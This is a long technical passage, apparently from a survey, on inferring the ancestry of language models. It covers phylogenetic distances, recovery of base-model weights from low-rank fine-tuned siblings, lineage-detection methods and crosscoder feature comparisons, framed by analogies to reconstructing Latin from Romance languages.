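Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, applied a distance from population genetics to language models. They treated prompts as genes and the models' continuations as variants of those genes. If P₁(a|g) is the proportion of times that the first model continues prompt g with a, the similarity of two models is

S = Σ P₁(a|g)P₂(a|g) / √(Σ P₁(a|g)² × Σ P₂(a|g)²),

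summed over all prompts and continuations, and the distance is −log S. Suppose that there is one prompt, which one model continues with "the" or "a" equally often and the other always with "the". Their similarity is 0.5/√(0.5 × 1) = 0.71 and their distance is 0.35. Yax and colleagues settled on 128 prompts with 32 continuations each as a good compromise between cost and precision. To allow for different tokenizers, they compared only the first four characters.

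They then built trees by neighbour joining, a standard method in biology. It joins two models, replaces them with a new node, calculates that node's distances to the remaining models, and repeats this until the tree is complete. An internal node therefore consists only of distances to other nodes, and has neither weights nor a most likely continuation for a prompt.

The trees can still be informative. Yax and colleagues tested the method on five models descended from Mistral 7B, each with an ancestry disclosed by its developers. With prompts from mathematical texts, the method recovered the documented tree exactly. With prompts from computer code, it found the right branches but put the root in the wrong place. In a larger comparison of 111 open and 45 closed models, it mostly grouped the models by family.

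The larger trees are misleading in two ways if we read them as histories. First, neighbour joining puts every model at the tip of a branch, which suits living species because their ancestors are normally extinct. Mistral 7B therefore appears beside its descendants OpenChat 3.5 and Zephyr 7B Alpha rather than as their ancestor. Second, some branches seem to reflect shared training text. OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models were close together, which Yax and colleagues attribute to training on versions of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. The distances also predicted benchmark scores for model families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.68, so they partly measure ability.

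*LLM DNA* covers 305 models from 153 organizations. The method gives each model 600 questions from six benchmarks and uses a separate model to convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents the answer's meaning. It then compresses each tested model's lists into one short vector. The distance between two models is the distance between their vectors.

To test these vectors, the researchers trained a classifier to distinguish 83 documented pairs of related models from 83 random pairs. In the best version, a related pair scored higher than a random one 99.2 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for a classifier based on PhyloLM's distances. But each test used only about 33 pairs, and two models chosen at random from so many organizations are usually easy to tell apart. Unrelated models with similar training, such as the two Qwen base models that CKA confused, are harder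 to distinguish.

The definition of descent in *LLM DNA* also makes the result less informative than it sounds. It counts a model as "evolved" from another if the difference in their behaviour is below some threshold, and it explicitly includes distillation. This difference is the same in both directions, so if B has evolved from A in this sense, then A has also evolved from B.

The researchers gave their tree a direction by placing the root halfway along the longest path between two tips. This works if all lineages change at about the same speed. Yet they conclude from the same tree that Qwen and Gemma evolve faster than Llama, which undermines the choice of root. Some evidence also suggests that the distances level off. Fine-tuning a Llama model on 10 mathematical examples moved its vector by 0.69, and 10,000 examples moved it by only 0.80.

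The resulting tree runs from older designs such as Flan-T5 to newer ones such as Llama and Qwen, roughly in order of release. Llama did not start from Flan-T5's weights, so this order may reflect the history of the field, but it is not a line of descent. Neighbour joining always returns a single tree, so it connected all 305 models. If two families began from separate random initializations, the node that joins them does not correspond to any model that existed.

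Even for a real family, describing the ancestor would require the data from which the distances were computed. With the Mistral descendants' continuations and some account of how fine-tuning changes them, someone could estimate how the parent would have continued each of the 128 prompts. This would partly reconstruct the parent's behaviour, but it would not determine its weights, since many different sets of weights could produce the same continuations.

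## What would a reconstructed ancestor of two models be, and can its weights be recovered?

A linguist who reconstructs a proto-language produces a list of words and sounds. For two AI models, there are at least five things someone might try to reconstruct. The Romance example gave three standards for judging them: specific ancestral forms such as \*kapra, the changes that turned those forms into the ones in each descendant, and predictions that new evidence can contradict.

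| Candidate | Specific forms | Changes leading to each descendant | Predictions to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the common base model | A value for every weight | The difference between each descendant and the base | The base's behaviour, and how further siblings differ from it |
| Random initialization | A value for every weight | The whole of training | Other models from the same seed should match it |
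| Input-output behaviour | Likely outputs for chosen inputs | Shifts in those outputs | The base's answers to new inputs |
| Features | A list of what the ancestor could recognize | Features gained, lost or altered | The same features in other descendants |
| Training data | Texts, or proportions of each kind of text | None, because texts do not turn into models | Which texts the models remember |

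If both models are fine-tuned versions of one base, the base's weights are the most informative candidate, because they also determine its behaviour and features. The random initialization matters mainly when two base models began from the same seed. Its values are specific but of little use, since an untrained network has practically no abilities, and they are hard to infer from the trained weights. An investigator with the original code could instead generate initial weights from different seeds and test each set against the trained model, but that would be choosing among candidates rather than reconstructing the weights.

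The training data are a common source, not an ancestor. An ancestor is an earlier model that developers can run, copy and turn into a descendant by adjusting its weights. A collection of texts has no weights, so two models with separate random initializations can learn from the same collection without sharing an ancestor.

*WARP* (2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of data used in fine-tuning. It approximates the path from the base model to the fine-tuned one by merging the two, and measures how well samples of each kind fit that path. The method needs the base model's weights, so it works only when the ancestor is already available.

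### Why the average of two siblings is not their parent

The simplest way to estimate a missing base model would be to average its children. If each child had moved away from the base in its own random direction, the changes would tend to cancel out.

Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, fine-tuned an image classifier trained on photographs twice for each of several new tasks, producing a pair of siblings per task. They then tested mixtures of each pair's weights, ranging from all of one sibling to all of the other. Accuracy did not drop between the two, and some mixtures did slightly better than either sibling. Mixtures of two networks trained from random weights did much worse than the networks themselves, even when both had started from the same random weights.

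A survey called *Model Merging* (2026) attributes the siblings' compatibility partly to the order of units that they inherit from the base. But a mixture that works well need not resemble the parent, as the distances between the weights show:

| New task | Sibling to sibling | Sibling to base | Average of the siblings to base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 237 | 215 |
| Clip art | 178 | 157 | 130 |
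| Quick drawings | 219 | 195 | 162 |
| Photographs of objects | 193 | 165 | 133 |

The last column follows from the other two by geometry. If both siblings are at distance s from the base and at distance d from each other, their average is √(s² − d²/4) from the base. The average was therefore only 9 to 19 per cent closer to the base than either sibling was.

The reason is that siblings trained for the same task change partly in the same way. Let θ₀ be the base's weights, c the change that all the siblings share and eᵢ the part peculiar to sibling i. The average of n siblings is

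θ₀ + c + (e₁ + … + eₙ)/n.

As n grows, the last term shrinks but c stays the same. Even for siblings with unrelated tasks and no shared change, the last term would shrink only in proportion to 1/√n.

Jang, Yun and Han (2024), in *Model Stock*, saw this happen with 50 copies of an image model that they fine-tuned on the same pictures with different random seeds. All 50 were almost exactly the same distance, 13.1, from their common centre. Averages of two copies were 9.2 from it, and averages of five were 5.6. The centre was a better version of the fine-tuned models, not the base model, and its accuracy was 80.6 per cent, compared with 79.7 per cent for a single copy. Developers who merge models usually want this improvement. Some merging methods, such as *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026), use the average and the base as two separate points to search from.

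The comparative method has the same weakness, which is why it could not recover the final *m* of Latin *hominem*.

Similarity scores are no better at locating the parent. For the X-ray task, Neyshabur and colleagues found that CKA was higher between siblings than between child and parent in all five layers they compared. In one early layer, it was 0.82 between siblings and 0.46 between child and parent.

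### How many siblings does it take?

To do better than the average, we need to know something about how the siblings changed. If they were fine-tuned with LoRA, we know that the change in each weight matrix has limited rank. A matrix of rank one is a single column multiplied by a single row, and a matrix of rank r is the sum of r such products. A change of rank 64 to a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns may alter all 16.8 million weights, but about half a million numbers are enough to describe it.

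Let W be a weight matrix of the unknown base, and suppose that two siblings have the matrices

X₁ = W + A and X₂ = W + B,

where A and B have rank one. W explains both siblings by changes of the permitted kind. But so does V = W + A + B, because

X₁ − V = −B and X₂ − V = −A,

and these also have rank one. Choosing the base that requires the smallest changes doesn't help, since the changes are exactly as large in both cases. W and V are the same distance from the siblings' average, on opposite sides of it. In general, infinitely many other matrices fit as well.

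A third sibling, X₃ = W + E, normally distinguishes W from V. Its difference from V is E − A − B, which has rank three if the siblings are in general position, meaning that the columns of A, B and E point in three independent directions and so do their rows. Random columns and rows in a large matrix almost certainly would.

The third sibling rules out every other alternative too. Suppose that some matrix W + C fits all three siblings. To fit the first two, the columns of C must lie in the plane that contains the columns of A and B. Likewise, they must lie in the plane of A and E and in the plane of B and E. These three planes share only the zero vector, so C is zero and the base is W. The argument extends to changes of rank r if the matrix is large enough to hold 3r independent directions. Meillet's principle also uses the number three, but here three is proven to be enough.

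A case with only three weights is easy to check. Suppose that each matrix has three rows and three columns, with zeros everywhere except on the diagonal. Its rank is then the number of diagonal entries that are not zero. The true base has 5, 5, 5 on the diagonal, and each sibling has changed one entry:

| | Sibling 1 | Sibling 2 | Sibling 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal entries | 6, 5, 5 | 5, 6, 5 | 5, 5, 6 |
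| Difference from 5, 5, 5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Difference from 6, 6, 5 | 0, −1, 0 | −1, 0, 0 | −1, −1, 1 |

Siblings 1 and 2 alone fit a base of 6, 6, 5 as well as they fit 5, 5, 5, but sibling 3 would need a rank-three change to descend from 6, 6, 5.

### Recovering a base model from its low-rank descendants

Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen (2024), in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models*, turned this idea into a working method, which they call Spectral DeTuning. They assume that an investigator has the full weights of n models, all made from the same base by LoRA, but neither the base itself nor a separate record of the changes. For each weight matrix, the method looks for a base W and changes M₁, …, Mₙ that minimize

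Σ ‖Xᵢ − (W + Mᵢ)‖², where each Mᵢ has rank at most r.

Finding W and all the changes at once is difficult, but either is easy to find if the other is known. The method therefore alternates between them:

1. Take the average of the siblings as the first estimate of W. In the small example, this is 5.33, 5.33, 5.33.
2. Subtract the estimate from each sibling and keep only the largest part of the difference that has rank r. For sibling 1, the difference is 0.67, −0.33, −0.33, and the largest part of rank one is 0.67, 0, 0.
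3. Subtract that part from the sibling, which leaves 5.33, 5, 5. Do the same for the others and average the results. The new estimate is 5.11, 5.11, 5.11.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

The error in the example falls by about a factor of three each round, from 0.33 to 0.11 to 0.04 and so on. With only siblings 1 and 2, step 2 would be a choice between two equally large parts, one leading towards 5, 5, 5 and the other towards 6, 6, 5.

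The investigator doesn't have to know the ranks in advance. Subtracting one sibling from another removes W, and the rank of what remains is at most the sum of the two siblings' ranks. If the differences among three siblings have ranks of 24, 40 and 48, and each equals that maximum, the siblings' own ranks must be 8, 16 and 32. Horwitz and colleagues tried this on hundreds of combinations of models and got the right ranks every time. They also found that it helps to start with changes of rank one and raise the limit gradually. This brought more than 95 per cent of the layers in an image generator to a very small error, compared with less than 40 per cent without it.

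They tested the method on three public base models: a vision model, the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and the language model Mistral-7B. The siblings of Stable Diffusion came from an online marketplace, where other people had adapted the model to draw things like pastries and small dragons. The group made the Mistral siblings itself, in two stages. The errors below are logarithms of the mean squared error, averaged over layers, so a value of −16 corresponds to an error of about 0.00000001 per weight:

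| Base model | Siblings | Error of their average | Error of the recovered base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | 5 | −5.2 | −15.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5 | −7.5 | −17.8 |
| Mistral-7B, siblings trained on example conversations | 12 | −9.3 | −16.5 |
| Mistral-7B, siblings then trained on preferences | 8 | −10.8 | −22.1 |

The recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a measure of visible difference between images, the recovered Stable Diffusion's images differed from the real one's by 0.009, while images from the average of its siblings differed by 0.482.

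This is nearly a full reconstruction. It gives the ancestor's value for every weight that changed in the siblings, and the change that produced each sibling. The restriction to low rank helps for the same reason that regular sound change helps in reconstructing languages. The change follows a few directions through the whole matrix, so each altered weight is evidence about the others.

The three base models are public, so the group could compare its results with the real ancestors, as Romance scholars can compare their reconstructions with Latin. The check is better than Latin because Mistral-7B is the actual parent and the algorithm's only inputs were the sibling models.

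If nobody has released the base model, two weaker checks are possible. The first is to measure how well the recovered base and changes fit the siblings. In the Stable Diffusion experiment, this fit was almost perfectly correlated (0.994) with the true error. The second is to test whether the recovered base differs from any further sibling by a matrix of low rank, as it should. A model with another base should fail this test. When Horwitz and colleagues included a descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.4 among descendants of version 1.5, its differences from them had full rank, which showed that it had a different base.

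The method still needed more than the three siblings that are enough in theory. The language model trained on preferences began to give the right answers only with eight siblings. These had learned from overlapping samples of the same data, so their changes were probably not in general position. An algorithm that improves its estimate step by step can also get stuck. Higher ranks make recovery harder too. In one series of tests on the vision model, the error rose from −15.6 for changes of rank 8 to −4.8 for rank 32, about as bad as the plain average in the main experiment.

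### What remains after full fine-tuning

When developers fine-tune all of a model's weights, the change to each weight matrix can have any rank. Any matrix could then be the base, because its difference from each sibling would be a permitted change. Horwitz and colleagues call this the most general case and probably the hardest, and they leave it unsolved. Their method is still used for low-rank changes. *LoREnc* (2026), which proposes a way to protect model weights, uses it to test that protection.

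A fully fine-tuned model contains much of its parent. In *Altair-Nidhogg* (2026), which compares ways of merging a small decision-making model, fine-tuning moved the weights a distance of 6.34, less than half a per cent of the weight vector's norm of 1,427. In the input embedding table, 81 per cent of the values were bit-for-bit identical to the parent's, but in the three layers examined only 6 or 7 per cent were.

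If several siblings agree exactly on a weight, the base almost certainly had that value. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) describes a network that takes another model's weights as input and predicts which ones fine-tuning changed. But knowing that a weight changed doesn't tell us its earlier value. Using the child's weights as a reconstruction of the parent's would be like using Italian as a reconstruction of Latin, which would also get most of \*kapra, \*karo, \*kapo and \*kura right. The half a per cent difference between parent and child includes everything the child learned in fine-tuning.

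### Choosing a parent from a list

Finding the parent is much easier if it is one of several known models. Yu and Wang (2024), in *Neural Lineage*, compare a child with each candidate after estimating what fine-tuning would have done to that candidate. Let f_p(x) be the candidate's output for input x, and let θ_p and θ_c be the weights of the candidate and the child. The estimated output after fine-tuning is

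f_p(x) + ∇f_p(x) · (θ_c − θ_p),

where ∇f_p(x) measures how the output responds to a small change in each weight. Suppose that a network has one weight, θ, and its output is θ². A parent with a weight of 3 has an output of 9. If its child has a weight of 3.1, the estimate is 9 + 6 × 0.1 = 9.6, very close to the child's real output of 9.61. For an unrelated candidate with a weight of 1, the estimate is 1 + 2 × 2.1 = 5.2.

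The comparison can use an ordinary similarity score, such as CKA. Yu and Wang also trained a separate detector network to recognize parents. In a demonstration with 300 models, it correctly identified every parent, grandparent and great-grandparent. They then built a model from layers of several others and fine-tuned it, and the detector traced each layer to its source.

*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) objects that the method needs the fine-tuning data, which someone who had copied a model would be unlikely to hand over. A more basic limitation for reconstruction is that the method, like REEF's ranking, always picks a model from the list, even if the real parent isn't on it.

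### Recovering the family tree from weights

*Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) describes MoTHer, a method for working out which models in a collection were fine-tuned from which, using only their weights. The models don't have to be divided into candidate parents and children beforehand.

The distance between two models' weights suggests whether they are parent and child. To tell which is the parent, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. For weights w with mean μ, it is the average of (w − μ)⁴ divided by the square of the average of (w − μ)². In the MoTHer experiments, kurtosis rose during training on large, general collections of data and fell during fine-tuning for a narrow task. The parent is therefore more likely to be the model with the higher kurtosis if the child was fine-tuned, and the one with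 the lower kurtosis if the child was trained on general data, so the user must know which kind of training took place. Like the linguist's rule that *k* often becomes ʃ, this is a rule of change, but it helps determine only the order of two models, not the weights of a third. An algorithm then looks for the tree with the smallest total distance that mostly respects these directions.

On 105 fully fine-tuned vision models from five families, MoTHer placed 94 per cent of the links correctly. Its accuracy was 79 per cent on a larger tree with five generations. On five versions of Stable Diffusion, its only mistake was placing version 1.4 as a child of version 1.3, when the two are siblings.

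A third model can also show which of two models is the parent. For each of the two, *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compares the path to the other with the path to a third member of the family. From the parent, the paths to two children usually point in very different directions. From a child, the paths to the parent and to a sibling point in more similar directions, because both involve undoing the child's own fine-tuning. If the two children have moved equally far from the parent at right angles to each other, the cosine of the angle between the paths is 0 from the parent and 0.71 from a child. The method takes the model with the lower cosine as the parent, and this was right for 95.3 per cent of parent-child decisions on 176 language models.

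The rule works only if the siblings have changed in sufficiently different directions. If they have moved equally far from the parent, the cosine between their changes must be below 0.5. The distances that Neyshabur and colleagues measured imply a cosine of about 0.36 for the clip-art siblings and 0.64 for the X-ray siblings, so the rule would probably mistake one of the X-ray siblings for the parent. MoTHer would also have trouble with the X-ray siblings, since they are closer to each other than to the base.

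One can draw such a tree without the weights. Ogawa and colleagues use the fact that fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and that the model's children inherit much of this increase. If B differs from A mainly by assigning a higher probability to the examples for one task, A is probably B's parent. Their method found 74 per cent of the parents in trees of seven or nine models, where guessing would find at most 17 per cent. But they had to know which model was the base, and they had the examples used in fine-tuning.

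In all these trees, every node is a model the investigator already has. If the common parent of two siblings is missing from the collection, MoTHer cannot add it. It may show one sibling as the other's parent, unless it assigns them to separate families.

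## Can features found in both models show what they inherited?

When developers have changed all of a model's weights, nobody can yet recover the exact weights of its parent. A more modest aim is to list the features the parent had. If two siblings both have a feature that responds to French words, perhaps their parent had it too. Linguists use similar reasoning to infer an ancestral word for "goat" from Italian *capra* and French *chèvre*.

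The inference works for words because *capra* and *chèvre* are cognates. English *goat* means the same as *chèvre* but comes from a different ancestral word. A feature found in two models may be more like *goat* and *chèvre*, since each model could have learned to respond to French from French texts.

### One dictionary for two models

To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on another model's activations. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The dictionary may contain 131,072 features, of which only 100 or 200 are active for a typical token. Researchers work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

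Dictionaries are too unstable for us to compare two models by training one for each and matching the entries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same model and data, changing only the random seed. In one case, dictionaries with about 131,000 entries for part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 per cent of their features. Matching entries could therefore make an exact copy of a model seem to have lost most of the original's features.

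A crosscoder uses a single dictionary for both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, which works as follows for models A and B:

1. Give both models the same text and record their activations at one layer, x_A and x_B.
2. Calculate a single strength for each feature i from both sets of activations: fᵢ = max(0, uᵢ · x_A + vᵢ · x_B + cᵢ).
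3. Rebuild each model's activations from these strengths, using a separate direction for each model. Apart from a constant, A's activations become Σ fᵢaᵢ and B's become Σ fᵢbᵢ.
4. Adjust uᵢ, vᵢ, cᵢ, aᵢ and bᵢ over many texts to make the following total as small as possible:

‖x_A − Σ fᵢaᵢ‖² + ‖x_B − Σ fᵢbᵢ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖).

The first two terms measure the error in reconstructing the activations. The third adds a penalty for every feature in use, scaled by λ, which keeps most feature strengths at zero.

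Each feature is then like a row in Campbell's table of Romance words, with one meaning and a separate form for each language. If a feature is useless for rebuilding A's activations, the charge shrinks aᵢ towards zero. Researchers can therefore sort the features by the relative length of their two directions:

score = ½ × (1 + (‖bᵢ‖ − ‖aᵢ‖) / max(‖aᵢ‖, ‖bᵢ‖)).

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature "base-only" up to 0.1, "shared" from 0.4 to 0.6 and "chat-only" from 0.9. If A is a base model and B its chat version, four features might come out like this:

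| Length in base | Length in chat model | Score | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | Shared |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | Base-only |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.975 | Chat-only |
| 1 | 2 | 0.75 | None of the three |

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups. Between four and five thousand were specific to each model, and the rest were shared. The researchers called these results very preliminary and could not readily interpret most of the model-specific features.

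For almost all the shared features, the directions in the two models were closely aligned, which is better evidence of inheritance than the fact that both models have the features. The direction that represents a concept depends heavily on the random initialization. Two random directions in a layer of 4,096 units typically have a cosine of about ±0.016 (1/√4,096). If thousands of features have cosines near 1 without anyone first aligning the two models' axes, the models almost certainly began from the same weights.

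A few thousand shared features in Claude had unrelated or even opposed directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way. In the comparison with languages, this would be like a word's form changing while its meaning stays the same.

### Features wrongly classed as new

Sorting features by the length of their decoder vectors can hide inheritance. Minder and colleagues found two ways a crosscoder can class a feature as chat-only even though the base model also has it.

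One is "complete shrinkage", which can happen when the base represents a concept only weakly. Suppose a feature has strength 2, its direction in the base should have length 0.1, and λ is 1. Setting this direction to zero adds (2 × 0.1)² = 0.04 to the error but reduces the penalty by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, so training removes the direction.

In "latent decoupling", the crosscoder splits a shared feature in two. A shared feature with a strength of 2 and a direction of length 1 in each model adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the training penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature with the same strength and directions add 2 × (1 + 0) + 2 × (0 + 1), which is also 4, so the penalty doesn't favor the single shared feature. The result is like a dictionary that lists *capra* and *chèvre* as unrelated words.

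Minder and colleagues check a chat-only feature by looking for its chat direction, bᵢ, in the base's activations. They find the number β that minimizes

Σ ‖βfᵢbᵢ − x‖², summed over many inputs,

once with the base's activations as x and once with the chat model's. The first β divided by the second is close to 0 if the feature is really specific to the chat model and close to 1 if both models have it equally. The method uses the chat model's direction in the base without translating it, so it depends on the coordinates that the chat model has inherited.

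They also tried a version called BatchTopK, which replaces the penalty with a limit. It allows an average of 100 active features per input and keeps those that contribute most. Splitting a shared feature in two now uses two of those places instead of one. They tested both versions on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat model. The original version found 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed the check, whereas most of BatchTopK's chat-only features passed.

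Many of BatchTopK's chat-only features were easy to interpret. One responded to false statements by the user, another to questions about the model's own experiences, and several to different reasons for refusing a request. About 40 per cent were active mainly on the markers that separate the turns of a conversation.

The researchers tested whether these features mattered by adding them to the base model's activations and passing the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. Near the start of a response, the more chat-specific half of the features closed 50 per cent of the gap in predictions, and the other half closed 6 per cent. The entire dictionary closed 78 per cent of the gap near the start but only 59 per cent over whole responses, so a list of features is an incomplete account of what fine-tuning changed.

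BatchTopK is also biased toward shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model takes precedence over one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model, because the total reduction is 1.2. When Minder and colleagues gave each model a separate budget, decoupling got worse. The number of features that a crosscoder classifies as shared therefore depends partly on its design. A crosscoder also cannot distinguish a new feature from an old one that has begun to respond to different inputs. Linguists face a similar difficulty when a word such as *caput* changes its meaning.

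### A dictionary for Llama and Qwen

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) applied the method to models with different architectures. They mainly compared Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations from matching pieces of text. To counter the bias towards shared features, they divided the dictionary in advance into features for Llama, for Qwen and for both. They set the large share of common features themselves by assigning at least 90 per cent of the entries to both models.

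A better test of the shared features was whether they could translate a new direction from one model to the other. Without using the crosscoder, the researchers found a direction in Llama that makes its answers sycophantic. No entry in the crosscoder's dictionary matched it well; the highest cosine similarity was 0.38. They then picked the shared features closest to this direction, looked up their directions in Qwen, and took a weighted average. When they added the result to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in a very similar way.

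This resembles how linguists use sound correspondences. They derive rules from known pairs of words, then use them to predict the counterpart of a word that wasn't among those pairs. A linguist who could do this for two languages would conclude that they were related. But neither Llama nor Qwen3 started from the other's weights. Their features can correspond because the models learned similar things from similar texts, since flattery, praise and agreement are related in much the same way in both training collections.

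Mappings between models are also much more flexible than sound laws. A linear map between two layers of 4,096 units has 16.8 million adjustable numbers, whereas five kinds of change were enough to derive the French words in the Romance example. A correspondence is weaker evidence of inheritance the more fitting it requires. For a model and its fine-tuned version, the directions mostly match without a map.

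Earlier research had already found shared features in networks that share no weights. In their history of the subject, Lindsey and colleagues mention curve detectors that occur in one vision model after another, and attention heads in different language models that look back at the previous token. Researchers have also found some features first in artificial networks and later in biological ones. A brain and an image classifier share no weights, so these features arose independently, as the torpedo shape did in sharks and dolphins.

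The features that Llama and Qwen do not share look more promising. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues had found that a crosscoder's model-specific features are hard to interpret because they tend to be active often and on unrelated inputs. With the divided dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken found a Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening the Qwen feature turned a refusal to discuss Tiananmen Square into propaganda, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.

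To check whether such features were exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the two models without using the dictionary, and used it to translate each feature's direction from one model to the other. They then added the direction to both models' activations and had another model, Claude, compare the effects. Both political features got the highest possible score for exclusivity. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five of their training runs with different seeds or dictionary divisions, and the American one in four. A feature can be exclusive in this sense even if the other model knows the concept. They make no claims about where the features came from.

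### Two siblings, their base and an outsider

One of their results shows why the origin matters. They found a similar Communist Party feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B and presented this as a replication in a separate model of Chinese origin. But that model was made by distilling R1 into Qwen's eight-billion-weight base model, which Qwen3-8B was also built from. Both may have inherited the feature from that base, or Alibaba and DeepSeek may each have added it later.

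How strongly two siblings' agreement points to their parent depends on how easily fine-tuning adds the feature. Let b be the probability, before we look at the siblings, that the parent had it. Let k be the probability that a child keeps an inherited feature, and g the probability that a child gains a missing one. If the siblings change independently, then

P(parent had it | both siblings have it) = bk² / (bk² + (1 − b)g²).

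If b = 0.5 and k = 0.95, the result is 99.7 per cent for a feature that fine-tuning seldom adds (g = 0.05), but only 53 per cent for one that nearly every developer of a chat model adds (g = 0.9). The refusal features that Minder and colleagues found may be the second kind. If so, a comparison of two chat models would wrongly assign them to the base, just as averaging siblings' weights keeps the change that all the siblings share.

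The base and an unrelated model can separate these possibilities:

| Which siblings have the feature? | Does the base have it? | Does the unrelated model have it? | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | Yes | No | Inheritance |
| Both | Yes | Yes | Inheritance, but the siblings alone would have been weak evidence of it |
| Both | No | Yes | Convergence |
| Both | No | No | Similar fine-tuning, or one sibling learned from the other's outputs |
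| One | Yes | Either | Inheritance, followed by loss in the other sibling |
| One | No | Either | A new feature |

With Qwen3-8B and the DeepSeek model as siblings, their common base, and Llama as the outsider, the experiment could run as follows:

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on all four models together. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the method is not limited to two.
2. Repeat the training with several seeds and keep the features that recur.
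3. Where a feature seems to be missing from a model, look for its direction in that model's activations. For Llama, this requires a fitted map.
4. Sort the features by the patterns in the table.
5. Compare the directions without fitting a map. Inherited features should have similar directions in the siblings and the base.
6. Repeat the analysis without the base, predict which features it has, and then check.

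Llama alone would be a poor control for the Communist Party feature, because it may lack the feature only because its training data lacked the relevant texts. A better control would be a model trained from scratch by another Chinese company. The best control would be a model trained on the same data as Qwen's base model, but from a different random initialization.

A feature's absence from the controls also means little if the dictionaries often miss features that are there. Suppose we train a separate dictionary for each of three controls, and each dictionary has a 30 per cent chance of finding a feature its model has. If all three controls have the feature, all three dictionaries would miss it 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). At a 90 per cent chance of finding it, they would all miss it only once in a thousand times.

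Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate this kind of chance for individual features. Stable features, which tend to reappear in new dictionaries, contribute most to rebuilding activations and predicting text. Unstable features respond mainly to rare surface forms, such as unusual strings of letters. Because responding to a particular rare string is of little use, two models are unlikely to learn to do it independently. The features that would be the best evidence of shared descent may therefore be the hardest to find again. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features reflect reproducible low-dimensional structure, which different dictionaries divide up differently. Comparing these small subspaces instead of individual features might recover some of the evidence.

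The last step of the experiment is like checking reconstructed Romance words against Latin, but the researchers would need a demanding standard. In Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary, more than 99 per cent of the fine-tuned model's features also belonged to the base model, so anyone could get that score by listing all the features of one fine-tuned model. Adding a second model fine-tuned from the same base is useful only if it helps to identify the few thousand features that fine-tuning added or removed, so the researchers should judge their success by those features.

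Researchers who have the base model from the start can follow descent directly. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues start with a dictionary trained on the model before fine-tuning, then fine-tune the dictionary too, to see how the features change. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) and *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) use crosscoders to track features through snapshots of one model taken during its original training. Such snapshots could show whether a feature arose before two lineages separated. These methods start from a known ancestor, as a history of French can start from Latin texts, so they don't have to infer an unknown one.

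### Would neurons be better units of comparison?

Some of these difficulties would disappear if researchers could directly compare the models' hidden units, often called neurons. A neuron is part of the model, so it does not depend on a dictionary's seed. It also has an arbitrary position in its layer, which Zhu and colleagues' test relies on. But researchers turned to dictionaries largely because single neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated things.

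Several researchers challenged that view in late 2026. In October, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* examined "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimated that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, but warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one counts as a single job.

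*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in those groups raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 per cent. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.

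Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One of their examples, neuron 2,760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, promotes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the writer of the fourth Gospel.

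A neuron like this could serve as a cognate. Each layer has 14,336 neurons, so if an independently trained model of the same design also had one "John" neuron in layer 28, the chance of finding it at position 2,760 would be 1 in 14,336. For two such neurons, the chance that both would match their positions in Llama would be about 1 in 200 million. A descendant of Llama would normally have both in the same positions. A match would therefore be evidence of inheritance, and what the neurons do would partly describe the ancestor, which a p-value from Zhu's test does not.

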